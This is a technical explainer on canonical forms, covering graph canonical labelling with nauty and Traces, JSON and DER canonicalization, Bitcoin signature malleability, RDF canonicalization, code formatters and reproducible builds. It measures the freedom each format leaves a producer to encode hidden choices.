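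The trials form a tree. At each leaf every vertex has its own colour, so each leaf gives a numbering of the vertices. The program applies each numbering to the graph and returns the greatest resulting labelled graph in some fixed order, for instance by comparing lists of edges. Isomorphic inputs give the same tree apart from the names of the vertices, so their leaves give the same labelled graphs and the program returns the same one.

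The ring's tree has six branches at the root. After choosing vertex 1, the target cell is {2, 6}, and choosing either vertex separates all the others, so the tree has 12 leaves. All 12 give the same labelled graph, because the ring has 12 automorphisms and each sends a given leaf to a different leaf. Likewise, the tree for the two triangles has 72 leaves, one for each automorphism. A graph with 20 vertices and no edges would have 20! leaves, which is too many for any program to visit in practice.

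Automorphisms make most of these visits unnecessary. When two leaves give the same labelled graph, matching up their numberings gives an automorphism. In the ring, the leaves "1, then 2" and "1, then 6" give the reflection that swaps 2 with 6 and 3 with 5. The leaf "2, then 1" gives another, which swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 6 and 4 with 5. Repeatedly combining these two reflections produces all 12 automorphisms. The program can infer that the six root branches are equivalent, so it stops after three leaves.

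The other way to prune uses node invariants, which are values that depend on the graph's structure but not on its numbering. Suppose a graph consists of a ring of six vertices and two triangles. All 12 vertices have two neighbours, so refinement leaves them in one cell. Fixing a vertex in the ring gives cells of sizes 1, 2, 2, 1 and 6, while fixing one in a triangle gives 1, 2 and 9. If the program ranks branches by their number of cells, it can drop the six triangle branches, which contain 1,728 of the tree's 2,592 leaves. Invariants used in practice also include details such as the number of edges between cells.

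Nauty explores the tree depth-first, keeping the first leaf and the best one found so far for comparison. Traces works level by level and keeps only the branches with the greatest invariant. This search reaches no leaves until the end, so Traces also follows a random path from each branch down to a leaf to discover automorphisms early. It compares invariants during refinement and can often abandon a branch before refinement finishes. By default, nauty chooses the first available target cell or the one with the most connections to other cells, whereas Traces prefers large cells because they make the tree shallower.

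These random steps do not change the canonical graph. McKay and Piperno prove that pruning always leaves at least one leaf with the greatest value, and all such leaves give the same labelled graph. Chance affects only how long the search takes and which of the tied leaves the program finds. However, the tied leaves number the input's vertices differently. The ring has 12 equally good assignments, so a producer who delivers the assignment along with the canonical graph has 3.6 bits of choice. A recipient can remove this choice by discarding the assignment. Any vertex data that matters should go into the initial colours, so that tied numberings put the same data in the same places.

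### Why the canonical form depends on the program

An adjacency matrix is a table with a 1 for each pair of vertices that share an edge and a 0 for each pair that don't. Each labelling of a graph gives a matrix that can be read as a string of digits. Defining the canonical form as the labelling with the least string would be simpler than defining it through a program, but finding that string is NP-hard.

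If the entries above the diagonal are read column by column, the first k(k − 1)/2 digits concern only vertices 1 to k. These digits are all 0 exactly when no two of those k vertices share an edge. The least string starts with as many zeros as possible, so the first vertices in its numbering form a largest possible set with no edges between them. Anyone who could compute the least matrix quickly could therefore find such a set quickly in any graph.

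Swapping edges and non-edges turns this into the problem of finding the largest clique, a group of vertices that are all joined to each other. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open when Fortnow wrote the post.

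Nauty and Traces avoid the problem by taking the best leaf of their own search tree, so the rules that build the tree define the canonical form. Banković, Drecun and Marić (2023), in *A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification*, emphasise that any refinement rule, target-cell rule and invariant will work if they satisfy certain conditions, chiefly that they do not depend on how the vertices are numbered. Different combinations can lead to different representatives, and nauty alone offers two target-cell rules and a choice of invariants. Nauty and Traces can both be correct and still return different forms for isomorphic graphs.

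People who want to compare canonical forms therefore have to agree on the program, its version and its options. A producer who can choose among eight settings, each giving a different form of a graph, has three bits of freedom. Agreeing on a version also makes it harder to adopt repairs to the software. The current release of the package is 2.9.3, and McKay and Piperno, in *nauty and Traces*, warn that version 2.9.0 introduced a serious bug in dreadnaut, one of the package's programs. If an upgrade changes the rules that build the tree, anyone who stores canonical forms has to recompute them.

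### Speed and hard graphs

McKay and Piperno compared their programs nauty and Traces with bliss, saucy and conauto, using the versions available in late 2012. They first renumbered each graph's vertices at random, because in some families the running time depends heavily on the numbering. Nauty was generally fastest on small graphs and some easy families, and Traces was faster on most of the difficult ones, sometimes by a large margin. Saucy is especially fast on graphs with many automorphisms that each move few vertices, but the version they tested computes only automorphisms, not canonical labellings.

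The main exception to Traces's lead was graphs made of separate or barely overlapping pieces. Bliss and conauto had special code for these, while the other programs treated the pieces together. *Classification of Boolean Cubic Forms in Ten Variables* (2026) reports the same problem, with plain search not sufficient for its graphs. The program used there labels disconnected pieces separately and sorts the results, and it splits connected graphs at vertices whose removal would disconnect them.

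In a larger test, Banković and colleagues ran nauty on 1,284 graphs from McKay and Piperno's benchmark library, with a limit of 60 seconds each. Nauty finished 1,170 of them, in 5.3 seconds on average, and ran out of time on the other 114 (9%). The library deliberately includes difficult graphs, so the failure rate on ordinary data would be much lower.

In *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026) review two results on the limits of individualization–refinement. In 1992 Cai, Fürer and Immerman constructed pairs of non-isomorphic graphs that colour refinement cannot distinguish. Its standard generalisations all fail on these pairs too, unless they compare groups of vertices whose size grows in proportion to the graph. Neuen and Schweitzer later proved that individualization–refinement takes exponential time on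 certain graphs, even with any fixed level of these stronger refinements. A specialised program can still compute a canonical labelling of Cai, Fürer and Immerman's graphs in linear time.

Hard graphs matter more when the producer is untrusted, because the producer may be able to choose one. A recipient who relabels every graph needs a time limit. If the recipient accepts graphs that exceed the limit without relabelling them, the producer can choose any vertex numbering, a choice of about 525 bits for a 100-vertex graph without symmetry. Rejecting those graphs prevents this but also excludes honest producers whose graphs happen to be hard.

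### What the theory guarantees

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism, although many people have claimed one. Nor has anyone shown that the problem is NP-complete, which would make it as hard as finding cliques. Theorists doubt that it is, because that would collapse a hierarchy of complexity classes they believe to be distinct. Piperno (2008) points out in *Search Space Contraction in Canonical Labeling of Graphs* that an efficient canonical labelling would give an efficient isomorphism test, so canonical labelling is at least as hard as testing isomorphism.

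László Babai's algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is close to polynomial because the exponent grows only as a power of log n. Harald Helfgott found an error in the proof, and Babai repaired it. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that Helfgott had confirmed the repair in a talk in Paris. Helfgott's account of the corrected algorithm gives a bound of exp(O((log n)³)).

The approach, which goes back to Eugene Luks, is quite different from nauty's search. The algorithm represents the renumberings that are still possible by a small set of generators, which combine to produce the rest, so it never has to list them all. It then uses the edges to rule out renumberings. The hard case arises when almost every rearrangement of a large set of labels is still allowed. Babai's algorithm tests small subsets of these labels to see whether their rearrangements extend to symmetries of the whole object.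 If they do, it has found real symmetry, and if they don't, it uses the failures to split the labels into smaller parts.

Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz improved the bound to n^O(log n) in November 2026. Their algorithm keeps its existing division of an instance when it solves auxiliary problems, so it doesn't lose progress. For graphs in which no vertex has more than d neighbours, the bound is n^O(log d). Du had stated the general bound earlier, but Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz describe an infinite family of graphs on which one of the tests in Du's argument fails.

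If we ignore the constants hidden in the O and use natural logarithms, Babai's bound for a graph with 1,000 vertices is about 10¹⁴³ steps and the new one is about 10²¹. Such a graph has about 10²⁵⁶⁸ numberings. The constants could change both bounds enormously. The bounds also describe the worst case, and nauty and Traces handle many graphs of this size quickly.

The new algorithm returns an isomorphism and a set of generators for the automorphisms, not a canonical form, which Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz treat as a separate task. Babai has also found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for canonical forms. This is consistent with the NP-hardness of finding the least adjacency matrix, because the algorithm can use a different representative that is easier to compute.

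The many AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 have not changed this. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists the company's results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields as of October 7, has an entry on the complexity of Weisfeiler–Leman refinement, the family of methods that generalises colour refinement, but no heading for a faster isomorphism test. A month later, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz still wrote that no general polynomial-time algorithm was known.

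Typical graphs are much easier to label than the worst case. If each pair of vertices in an n-vertex graph gets an edge at random, with a probability somewhat above (ln n)/n, colour refinement alone yields a canonical labelling in nearly linear time. Regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same number of neighbours, were harder because colour refinement cannot distinguish their vertices. Zhukovskii (2026), in *Canonical labelling of random regular graphs*, proves that a polynomial-time algorithm labels almost all of them, whatever the number of neighbours, in the sense that the exceptions become a vanishing fraction as n grows. This gives little assurance to someone who receives a graph from a producer able to search for exceptions.

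### Databases, classifications and chemical names

Canonical labelling is most useful for large collections. Checking a million graphs for duplicates pair by pair would take about 500 billion isomorphism tests. With canonical labelling, a program labels each graph once and sorts the results, which puts duplicates next to each other. The House of Graphs, an online database of graphs that mathematicians have found interesting, uses canonical forms to check whether it already holds a submitted graph. Programs that handle linked data, a web format that stores facts as a graph, also need canonical labelling to recognise when two graphs are the same.

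The work on classifying Boolean cubic forms separates most cases with simpler statistics, based on counting closed walks through each graph, and uses canonical labelling for the rest. Whenever the program reports that two graphs are isomorphic, it recovers the matching of vertices and checks it directly on the adjacency matrices. The project uses hashes, short fingerprints of the canonical forms, only for convenience and never as evidence on their own. These precautions make a false report of isomorphism very unlikely. A bug that gave two isomorphic graphs different forms would be harder to catch, because there would be no matching to check.

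Chemists use the same technique to name molecules. A molecule is a graph whose vertices are atoms, coloured by element, and whose edges are bonds, coloured by type. SMILES, a common notation, writes a molecule as a line of text by walking from atom to atom. Ethanol can be CCO, OCC or C(O)C, depending on where the walk begins and which branch it takes first, and a large molecule has many such strings. To produce a canonical SMILES, software labels the atoms canonically and uses the labels to choose the walk.

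Different chemistry packages use different labelling rules, so a "canonical SMILES" is canonical only within one package, and sometimes only within one version of it. The International Chemical Identifier (InChI) avoids this problem through an agreed standard and shared reference software. The InChI for ethanol is InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3, where "1S" means version 1 of the standard form.

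InChI also uses a broader equivalence relation than SMILES. Some molecules readily switch between two forms that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom. For example, 2-pyridone and 2-hydroxypyridine are two such forms, and they have the same standard InChI but normally have different SMILES strings. This suits someone searching a catalogue for a substance but not someone who needs to record which form is present.

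### Certifying a canonical labelling

One can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying a matching of their vertices, which anyone can check edge by edge. Proving that two graphs are *not* isomorphic is harder, since nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short. One can compare their canonical forms, but then the conclusion depends on the correctness of a long, highly optimised program. Banković and colleagues therefore make the labelling program write a proof that its output is the canonical form, and a much simpler program can check that proof.

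The proof is a list of small steps that follow the search tree. Each step applies one of 18 rules to establish a fact, such as "this is the refined colouring after fixing vertex 1" or "this branch doesn't lead to the chosen leaf". The checker accepts a step only if earlier steps have established the facts it relies on and the checker's own calculations, such as recounting neighbours, confirm it.

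A proof for the 6-cycle could first show that refinement leaves a single cell, so the tree has a branch for each of the six vertices. It could then give the two reflections found earlier, which the checker confirms by testing that they preserve the edges. Together, the reflections link 1 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 4. All six vertices are therefore interchangeable, and the proof can discard the branches for vertices 2 to 6 without exploring them. Inside the branch for vertex 1, the first reflection rules out vertex 6 in the same way. Only the leaf "1, then 2" remains, and its numbering gives the canonical form.

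Banković and colleagues' checker has about 1,600 lines of C++, mostly simple brute-force code. They proved in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, that the rules lead only to correct canonical forms. They also verified an abstract description of the checker, but not the C++ program, so users still have to trust or inspect that code.

Banković and colleagues tested the method on the 709 graphs that their own labelling program, morphi, could solve within 60 seconds without writing proofs. The checker accepted the proofs for all 709. During development, it rejected incorrect proofs caused by bugs in morphi, including refinement errors that had produced incorrect canonical forms. It also detected several bugs that the researchers had planted as a test.

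Writing the certifying proof took slightly longer on average than the search, so the two together took more than twice as long as the search alone. Checking the proof usually took longer than both steps combined. Together, those steps averaged 56% of the checking time, and in the worst case checking took more than 300 times as long as both.

These figures are for proofs that morphi writes after the search, when it already knows the best leaf and the automorphisms and can discard branches early. Writing a proof during the search takes about as much time, but the proofs written afterwards were about two-thirds the length on average and took a little over half the time to check.

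The certificates apply only to morphi's canonical form, not to nauty's, because a proof about a search tree has to use the rules that built it. Morphi is considerably slower than nauty, which solved 461 more graphs from the same library. Banković and colleagues think it would be relatively easy to adapt their proof system to other programs' rules, but they expected that making nauty write proofs would be difficult because its code is complex and highly optimised.

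A recipient of an untrusted graph can relabel it, which is often faster than checking a certificate. The certificate helps if the recipient isn't willing to trust a large labelling program, or if a dispute depends on two graphs not being isomorphic. The same labelling can have many valid certificates, since a proof can take its steps in different orders or include unnecessary ones. A recipient who wants to limit what the producer can pass on should check the certificate, keep the canonical graph and delete the certificate.

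## Canonical encodings and code formatters

Even when the producer and recipient agree on a canonical graph, their files can differ, because most file formats offer many ways to write the same content. This matters when someone signs a file. The signing program combines a private key with the file's hash, a fingerprint that is often 256 bits long. Changing one character gives an unrelated hash, so if other software later adds a space, the signature stops matching, although the content is the same. The signer and the checker must therefore hash exactly the same bytes.

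JSON, a text format for data, allows the same object to be written in many ways. An object is a collection of keys with values, such as {"item": "tea", "price": 4.5}, and the order of the keys has no meaning. An object with eight keys can therefore be written in 8! = 40,320 orders, which gives the producer 15.3 bits of freedom. If no value is itself an object or array, the object has 33 symbols (braces, keys, colons, values and commas), and the choice of whether to put a space in each of the 32 gaps between them adds 32 bits. Longer runs of spaces add more. The number 4.5 can also be written as 4.50 or 45e-1. Any letter in a string can be replaced by its code, such as \u0041 for A, which adds at least one bit per letter.

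One solution is to sign the bytes as sent and never rewrite them. JSON Web Signature, a widely used standard, encodes the data as a string of plain letters, digits and a few other characters that software is unlikely to alter, but people and ordinary tools can no longer read the data directly. Another solution is to leave the data as JSON and have both sides canonicalize it before hashing.

### The JSON Canonicalization Scheme

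Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, specify a method of the second kind, also known as RFC 8785. A program that follows it takes these steps:

- It checks that no object repeats a key, that all text is valid Unicode, and that every number fits the standard 64-bit floating-point format.
- It removes all whitespace between symbols.
- It escapes only quotation marks, backslashes and control characters in strings, each in one prescribed way, and writes every other character as itself.
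- It writes numbers as JavaScript does, so 4.50 becomes 4.5, 2e-3 becomes 0.002 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30.
- It sorts the keys of every object, including objects inside other objects.
- It encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes.

For example, { "price": 4.50, "item": "\u0074ea" } becomes {"item":"tea","price":4.5}.

Even sorting needs a precise definition. JCS compares keys by their UTF-16 code units, the internal representation in JavaScript and Java. An emoji takes two code units, and the first is lower than the code units of some Hebrew letters, so the emoji sorts before those letters. A program that sorted by UTF-8 bytes would put the emoji after those letters, and its signatures would fail. Most keys contain only plain English letters, which sort the same way in both encodings, so a programmer could easily miss the mistake in testing.

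JCS never reorders arrays, because the order of an array can have meaning. If one of the eight values is an array of ten guests, the encoding keeps the 21.8 bits in their order. JCS also leaves the contents of strings unchanged and doesn't apply Unicode normalization, so the two encodings of Ç remain different. Dates and very large numbers have to be written as strings. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of a large number written as "055". Some parsers convert it to a number and write it back as "55", which breaks the signature.

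With a JCS signature, the producer sends the original JSON and the checker canonicalizes a copy, so all 40,320 key orders pass with the same signature. A message hidden in the key order therefore reaches the recipient intact. To remove it, the recipient has to keep the canonical copy and discard the original, which is easy because the canonical copy is itself valid JSON.

The signature can also carry a hidden message. ECDSA, a common signature method, uses a fresh random number each time, so the key holder can sign the same data in a huge number of ways. To hide ten bits, the signer can keep signing until the last ten bits of the signature match the message, which takes about 1,000 attempts. Signers can instead derive the number from the private key and the data, but a recipient without that key can't check that they did.

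### Parsers that disagree

Canonicalization begins with parsing, and two parsers can read the same bytes differently. The object {"amount": 10, "amount": 1000} repeats a key. Some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so the program that checks the signature may approve 10 while the program that makes the payment sends 1,000. The database CouchDB had a flaw of this kind until 2017. If a request to create an account contained two lists of roles, CouchDB checked the second list when deciding whether to allow the request but took the account's permissions from the first, because it used a different parser for each step. Anyone could become an administrator by putting that role in the first list.

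JCS forbids repeated keys, but a canonicalizer often can't enforce this. JavaScript's standard parser, for instance, silently keeps only the last value, so the repetition is gone before the canonicalizer runs. The parser has to reject such objects.

Numbers cause a similar problem. JSON allows −0, but JavaScript writes it as 0, so someone can change 0 to −0 in signed data without invalidating the signature. A correction to the standard now advises parsers to stop with an error when they meet −0. Long numbers are riskier because standard floating-point can't represent some of them exactly. A program that uses it reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. Both numbers then have the same canonical form, but a payment program that reads exact integers would distinguish them. Rundgren and colleagues require programs to send such numbers as strings.

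### Rejecting instead of rewriting

A recipient can avoid rewriting data by accepting only the canonical form. The Distinguished Encoding Rules (DER), which many systems use for certificates and signatures, work this way. They restrict the older Basic Encoding Rules (BER), which allow several encodings of the same value. IETF's *Layman's Guide to ASN.1* (2026) describes DER as giving each value a unique encoding.

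For example, BER can encode the length of a 70-byte field as the single byte 46 in hexadecimal. It also allows 81 46 (81 means that one length byte follows), 82 00 46, and so on up to 126 length bytes. The choice among these 127 encodings can carry almost 7 bits of information. DER allows only the shortest encoding.

Bitcoin adopted this rule for its signatures in 2015. The computers in its network, called nodes, keep a shared list of payments and must all agree on which payments are valid. The main Bitcoin software used a general-purpose library, OpenSSL, to read signatures, so OpenSSL's behaviour unintentionally became part of Bitcoin's rules. In January 2015 a new release of OpenSSL stopped accepting signatures that departed from DER, and some nodes that had installed it rejected payments that the rest had accepted.

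*Strict DER signatures* (Wuille, 2015) proposed that every node reject any signature not encoded in DER. The check has 14 short tests, such as whether the lengths add up and whether a number starts with an unnecessary zero byte. It never repairs a signature, so it doesn't have to interpret all the odd encodings that BER allows.

Wuille's *Disclosure* (2015), published after the rule took effect, revealed a more serious problem that the rule had solved. On 64-bit Linux and Mac computers, OpenSSL accepted signatures whose length was encoded in five bytes, but on Windows and 32-bit systems it rejected them. One payment with such a signature in an accepted block, the batch in which the network records payments, could have split the network into two groups with different records. Wuille had found no cryptographic library that read all of BER correctly, and the five he named included his own.

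### Signatures with two valid forms

Strict DER fixes how to write the two numbers r and s that make up an ECDSA signature, but if (r, s) is valid, so is (r, n − s), where n is the large odd number at which the arithmetic wraps around. To check a signature, a program computes a point on a curve from the message, the public key and the signature, and tests whether the point's horizontal coordinate matches r. The calculation divides by s throughout, and n − s is the same as −s in this arithmetic, so replacing s with n − s reflects the point without changing its horizontal coordinate. Anyone can make this change without the private key.

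A rule can pick one of the two values of s. If n were 13, a signature with s = 5 would have a twin with s = 8. Bitcoin's rule accepts only the smaller value, 5. An earlier version, in *Only create signatures with even S, and verification mode to check*, chose the even value, 8. Either rule works and removes one bit of freedom per signature, since exactly one of the two numbers is even and exactly one is below n/2.

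Bitcoin identified a payment by the hash of all its bytes, including the signature, so anyone who altered the signature's form could give a payment a new identifier without changing who paid whom. *Bitcoin Transaction Malleability and MtGox* (Decker and Wattenhofer, 2014) describes how an attacker could profit by withdrawing money from an exchange, intercepting the payment on the network and sending out an altered copy. Only one of the two can go through. If the copy does, an exchange that looks only for the original identifier concludes that the payment failed and refunds the attacker or pays again.

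MtGox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, blamed this attack in February 2014 for its losses, which it put at more than 850,000 bitcoins when it went bankrupt later that month. Decker and Wattenhofer had recorded payments on the network since January 2013. They found only 421 attacks before MtGox stopped withdrawals, involving about 1,800 bitcoins. Only about a fifth of the altered copies went through, so attackers could have stolen at most about 386 bitcoins. The recordings can't rule out thefts before January 2013. After MtGox publicly blamed the attack, others tried it 25,752 times in two days.

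In every case in these records that Decker and Wattenhofer could classify, the attackers had used a longer instruction for loading the signature, three bytes instead of one, rather than flipping s. In *Dealing with malleability*, Wuille (2014) listed nine ways to alter a payment and proposed rules against seven of them. One of the other two was for the key holder to sign again, which no rule can prevent. The proposal was too broad to settle quickly, and the developers never put it into effect.

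In autumn 2015, attackers flipped s in so many payments that altered ones made up about 60% of some blocks. The Bitcoin developers then debated whether nodes should reject the larger s or replace it with the smaller one. In *Test LowS in standardness, removes nuisance malleability vector* (gmaxwell, 2015), one developer estimated that 85–95% of payments already used the smaller s. Rejecting the rest would block people with old software. Replacing s would let their payments through, but another developer objected that it would change the payments' identifiers, just as the attackers did. The developers settled on rejection by default, though some miners, who assemble the blocks, might correct signatures for a while.

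Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, has not passed on payments with the larger s since version 0.11.1, but it still accepts them inside a block. A proposal to make them invalid everywhere stalled. As of July 2026, the rule was still only a policy for passing payments on, according to Learn Bitcoin's *Low-S Signatures*. The developers had thought of the rule as a simple upper limit on s, until they found that the software skipped the test if r was out of range. An exact description then took a page of text and examples, according to *Implement LOW_S and NULLDUMMY softfork (BIP146)*. The more effective fix was a newer type of payment whose identifier leaves out signatures, so altering them no longer changes it.

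Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, did make the larger s invalid in payments. However, according to the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the function that programs on the network use to check signatures still accepts both values of s. A program that recognises used signatures by their bytes could therefore treat a copy with the other s as a new signature.

### Linked data with unnamed nodes

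Sorting is enough for JSON because every key has a name. RDF, the web's format for linked data, also allows nodes without names. An RDF dataset is a set of statements such as "x knows y" and "y has the name Ana", where x and y may be temporary labels the writer chose for unnamed nodes. Two datasets are equivalent if relabelling these nodes makes them identical, so canonicalizing a dataset is a graph-labelling problem.

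*RDF Dataset Canonicalization* (Longley, 2024) gives the standard method, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommends. For each unnamed node, a program collects the statements that mention it, replaces the node with a and every other unnamed node with z, sorts the statements and hashes them. In the example, the statement for x becomes "a knows z", and the statements for y become "a has the name Ana" and "z knows a". The hashes differ, so the program numbers the two nodes in the order of their hashes. It then writes out all the statements with the new labels and sorts them.

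If several nodes have the same hash, the program follows their links outwards and hashes what it finds. It tries every order of the neighbours it can't yet tell apart and keeps the alphabetically first result. Ten indistinguishable neighbours can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the search can branch again at each neighbour. Longley notes that real data rarely if ever causes trouble, but an attacker can construct a small dataset that takes the program an impractically long time to process.

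Longley therefore expects implementations to give up on such data, and the official tests include a "poison" dataset on which a program should report an error. RDF.ex's *RDF.Canonicalization* describes one implementation that by default allows 50 calls to the slow procedure per unnamed node. If implementations have different limits, one can produce a canonical form for a dataset that another gives up on, so one party may sign data that another refuses to check.

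The output also depends on the version and settings. The 2015 version of the method wrote some control characters differently, and choosing another hash function generally changes the labels. Longley also warns that only some software converts language tags such as en-US to lower case, which leads to different hashes for the same text. Because the labels depend on the whole dataset, someone who receives only part of it may be able to infer something about what the sender removed.

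### Code formatters

Programmers use formatters to end arguments about layout. A formatter parses source code into a tree of statements and expressions, discards most of the layout and prints the tree by fixed rules. Go comes with one called gofmt, and many Python projects use Black. Black turns x=[1,2 , 3] into x = [1, 2, 3] and changes most single quotation marks around strings to double ones.

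Formatters don't make even the layout canonical. Gofmt and Black generally keep a single blank line where the author left one between statements, so a function with 20 simple statements has 19 gaps where the author can choose whether to leave a blank line, which gives 19 bits of choice. Gofmt also keeps many of the author's line breaks. Black chooses line breaks itself, but it prints a list with one item per line if the author puts a comma after the last item. Authors can also switch Black off for part of a file with a special comment.

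The larger choices concern content, which a formatter deliberately leaves alone:

- **Names.** If each of ten variables could plausibly have any of four names, the choice is worth 20 bits.
- **Order.** Functions stay in the order in which the author wrote them, as they do in the compiler example.
- **Comments.** Their wording is free text, with no clear upper limit on what it can carry.
- **Algorithm.** A program can sort a list in many ways, and one author may write a loop where another calls a library.

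Formatting AI-written code therefore removes only a small part of the choices that went into it.

A formatter can also change what a program does if it parses the code incorrectly. Black guards against this by parsing the file before and after formatting with Python's own parser, and it doesn't save the result if the two syntax trees differ beyond a few permitted details. This check doesn't depend on Black's printing rules being right.

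Formatters are not always idempotent. When Black splits a long list over several lines, it adds a comma after the last item. On the next pass, Black treats that comma as an instruction to keep the list split, which can change the layout. Black therefore formats a changed file twice and reports an error if another pass would change it again. Otherwise, a freshly formatted file could fail the test c(x) = x.

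Many projects apply that test. Black can check whether a file is already formatted without changing it, and gofmt can list the files it would change, so a project can reject an unformatted contribution instead of rewriting it. The result depends on the formatter's version. Gofmt began to reformat documentation comments in Go 1.19, so files that had passed with the previous version could fail. Black's developers promise to keep the standard style fixed within each calendar year and save changes for January.

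## Making compilation deterministic

Most people install software as a binary that somebody else compiled, and they can't easily tell whether it comes from the published source. Anyone with the source could check by recompiling it and comparing the results, but compiling the same source twice often produces different bytes.

The Reproducible Builds project works to change this. It calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical artifacts. The authors or distributors decide which artifacts count, and they usually include executables, packages and disk images but not build logs. Rebuilders normally compare hashes, so they don't need to exchange the files. The definition's wording is not quite settled, and one of the notes from Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions* at a 2025 summit was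 that it "doesn't hold for everyone".

A reproducible build doesn't have to produce the same bytes in every environment. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* calls identical output everywhere unfeasible, because new compiler versions optimise differently. The producer therefore has to describe the environment, at least by listing the tools and their versions. Some projects also specify the operating system, build directory, user name, language settings or time zone.

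Besides the source files, build tools may read the clock, the name of the current directory, the number of processors or the operating system's random numbers. If any of these affects the output, two builds of the same source can differ. Engineers can stop the tool from using such an input, fix it to a constant, or declare its value so that rebuilders can supply the same one. Declaring it makes the build repeatable but still lets the producer choose the value.

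### An archive built twice

Suppose a build generates three files, a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, and packs them with tar, the standard Unix archiving program. Ana runs the build at 10:00:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, and Ben runs it on his own computer a minute later. Their files have the same contents, but their archives differ.

According to GNU's *Tar Internals*, tar stores each file as a 512-byte header followed by the contents in 512-byte blocks, so each of these files takes up 1,024 bytes. The header has a fixed place for each detail about the file and stores numbers in base 8, so Ana's user number, 1000, appears as 1750.

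| Header field | Starts at byte | Ana's build | Ben's build | Option that removes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 100 | 0000644 | 0000664 | `--mode=go+u,go-w` |
| Owner's number | 108 | 0001750 | 0001751 | `--owner=0` |
| Modification time | 136 | 15303515240 | 15303515334 | `--mtime` with an agreed date |
| Checksum | 148 | some number | 12 higher | none needed |
| Owner's name | 265 | ana | ben | `--numeric-owner` |

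The permissions differ because Ben's computer lets other members of his group edit new files. The modification time counts seconds since the start of 1970, so the two values are 60 apart. The checksum is the sum of all the bytes in the header, so it will match again once the other fields do. At least ten bytes differ in each header, including two or more in the checksum.

The order of the files can differ too, because tar by default adds them in the order the filesystem lists them, which might be a, b, c for Ana and c, a, b for Ben. `--sort=name` fixes this. GNU's *Making tar Archives More Reproducible* also recommends options that leave out the group and the times each file was last opened or changed. If Ana compresses the archive with gzip, she also needs `--no-name`, because the gzip header has four bytes for a modification time.

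With these options and the same version of tar, the two archives are identical. In effect, tar canonicalizes the set of files, because the output depends only on their names and contents. Without the options, a producer who could set each file's time to any second of one day would have 16.4 bits of freedom per file, or 49 bits for all three, and choosing the order of the files would add 2.6 bits.

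One of GNU's recommended options, `--clamp-mtime`, replaces only modification times later than the agreed date, so the producer can still choose any earlier time. This suits honest developers, who may want to preserve the real dates of old files, but a recipient who doesn't trust the producer should give every file the same date.

### Timestamps

In his slides *reproduce.debian.net* (2026), Holger Levsen, a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, lists the common reasons builds fail to reproduce: "timestamps" six times, then "build paths" twice, then "all the rest". Archives record dates, and so do many compilers, document generators and installers.

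The usual remedy is SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to the programs it starts). The specification by Reproducible Builds (2015) requires it to hold a whole number of seconds since the start of 1970 and to depend only on the source code. Debian can take it from the latest entry in a package's changelog, and other developers can use the date of the latest commit (recorded change to the source). Tools must write this value wherever they would have written the current time. It is also more informative than the build date, which doesn't show the software's age because old software can be compiled at any time.

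Each tool has to support the variable, and after more than ten years some still don't. The April 2026 report by Reproducible Builds (2026) lists a patch that would make binutils, a standard set of tools for handling binaries, use the variable when writing the header of a library file. Documents are affected too. Pandoc's *Reproducible builds* explains that this document converter puts a timestamp into Word and EPUB files unless the variable is set.

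For tools that ignore the variable, the libfaketime library can intercept requests for the time and return a fixed date. This goes wrong if any build step measures elapsed time, and Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps* reports that libfaketime interacted badly with parallel compilation in the Tor Browser. Another option is to run each build in a virtual machine whose clock starts at the same moment. But the clock keeps running during the build, so timestamps that include minutes or seconds can still differ.

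SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is a declared input. A producer who also makes the commits can usually choose the commit dates, and choosing any second within a day gives 16.4 bits of choice, once for the whole build.

### Build paths

Compilers record the paths of source files so that a debugger can find them. C programs can also include these paths in their error messages. Compiling /home/ana/project/main.c and /home/ben/project/main.c can therefore give different binaries even if the two files are identical.

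GCC and Clang, the two main open-source C compilers, have an option that replaces the start of each path with something neutral. But some packages save their compiler options, and this option contains the original path, so the path can still end up in the output. Cascadian (2020) recalls in *setting -fdebug-prefix-map via envvar* that reproducible-builds developers had proposed passing the replacement in an environment variable, but the GCC maintainers did not want to accept input from one.

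The simplest workaround is to declare a build directory and use it every time. The Linux distribution openSUSE, for example, always builds in /home/abuild. The disadvantage is that every rebuilder has to use the same directory, and nobody notices if the path gets into the output.

### Order, language and time zone

The order in which a filesystem lists files affects compiled programs as well as archives. *Reproducible Builds in August 2025* (Lamb, 2025) describes a Debian package, duperemove, whose pieces appeared to be linked in whatever order the filesystem returned them.

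The files need to be sorted, but the sort order can depend on the computer's language settings. Under typical English settings, apple.c comes before Zebra.c. Under the C setting, which compares character codes, Zebra.c comes first because capital letters have lower codes. Build scripts therefore use the C setting when sorting.

Time zones cause similar trouble, since it can be 1 December in Berlin while it is still 30 November in New York. In July 2026 Debian's reviewers recorded a new type of problem in which output from the font editor FontForge varied with the time zone. Setting the zone to UTC removes the difference.

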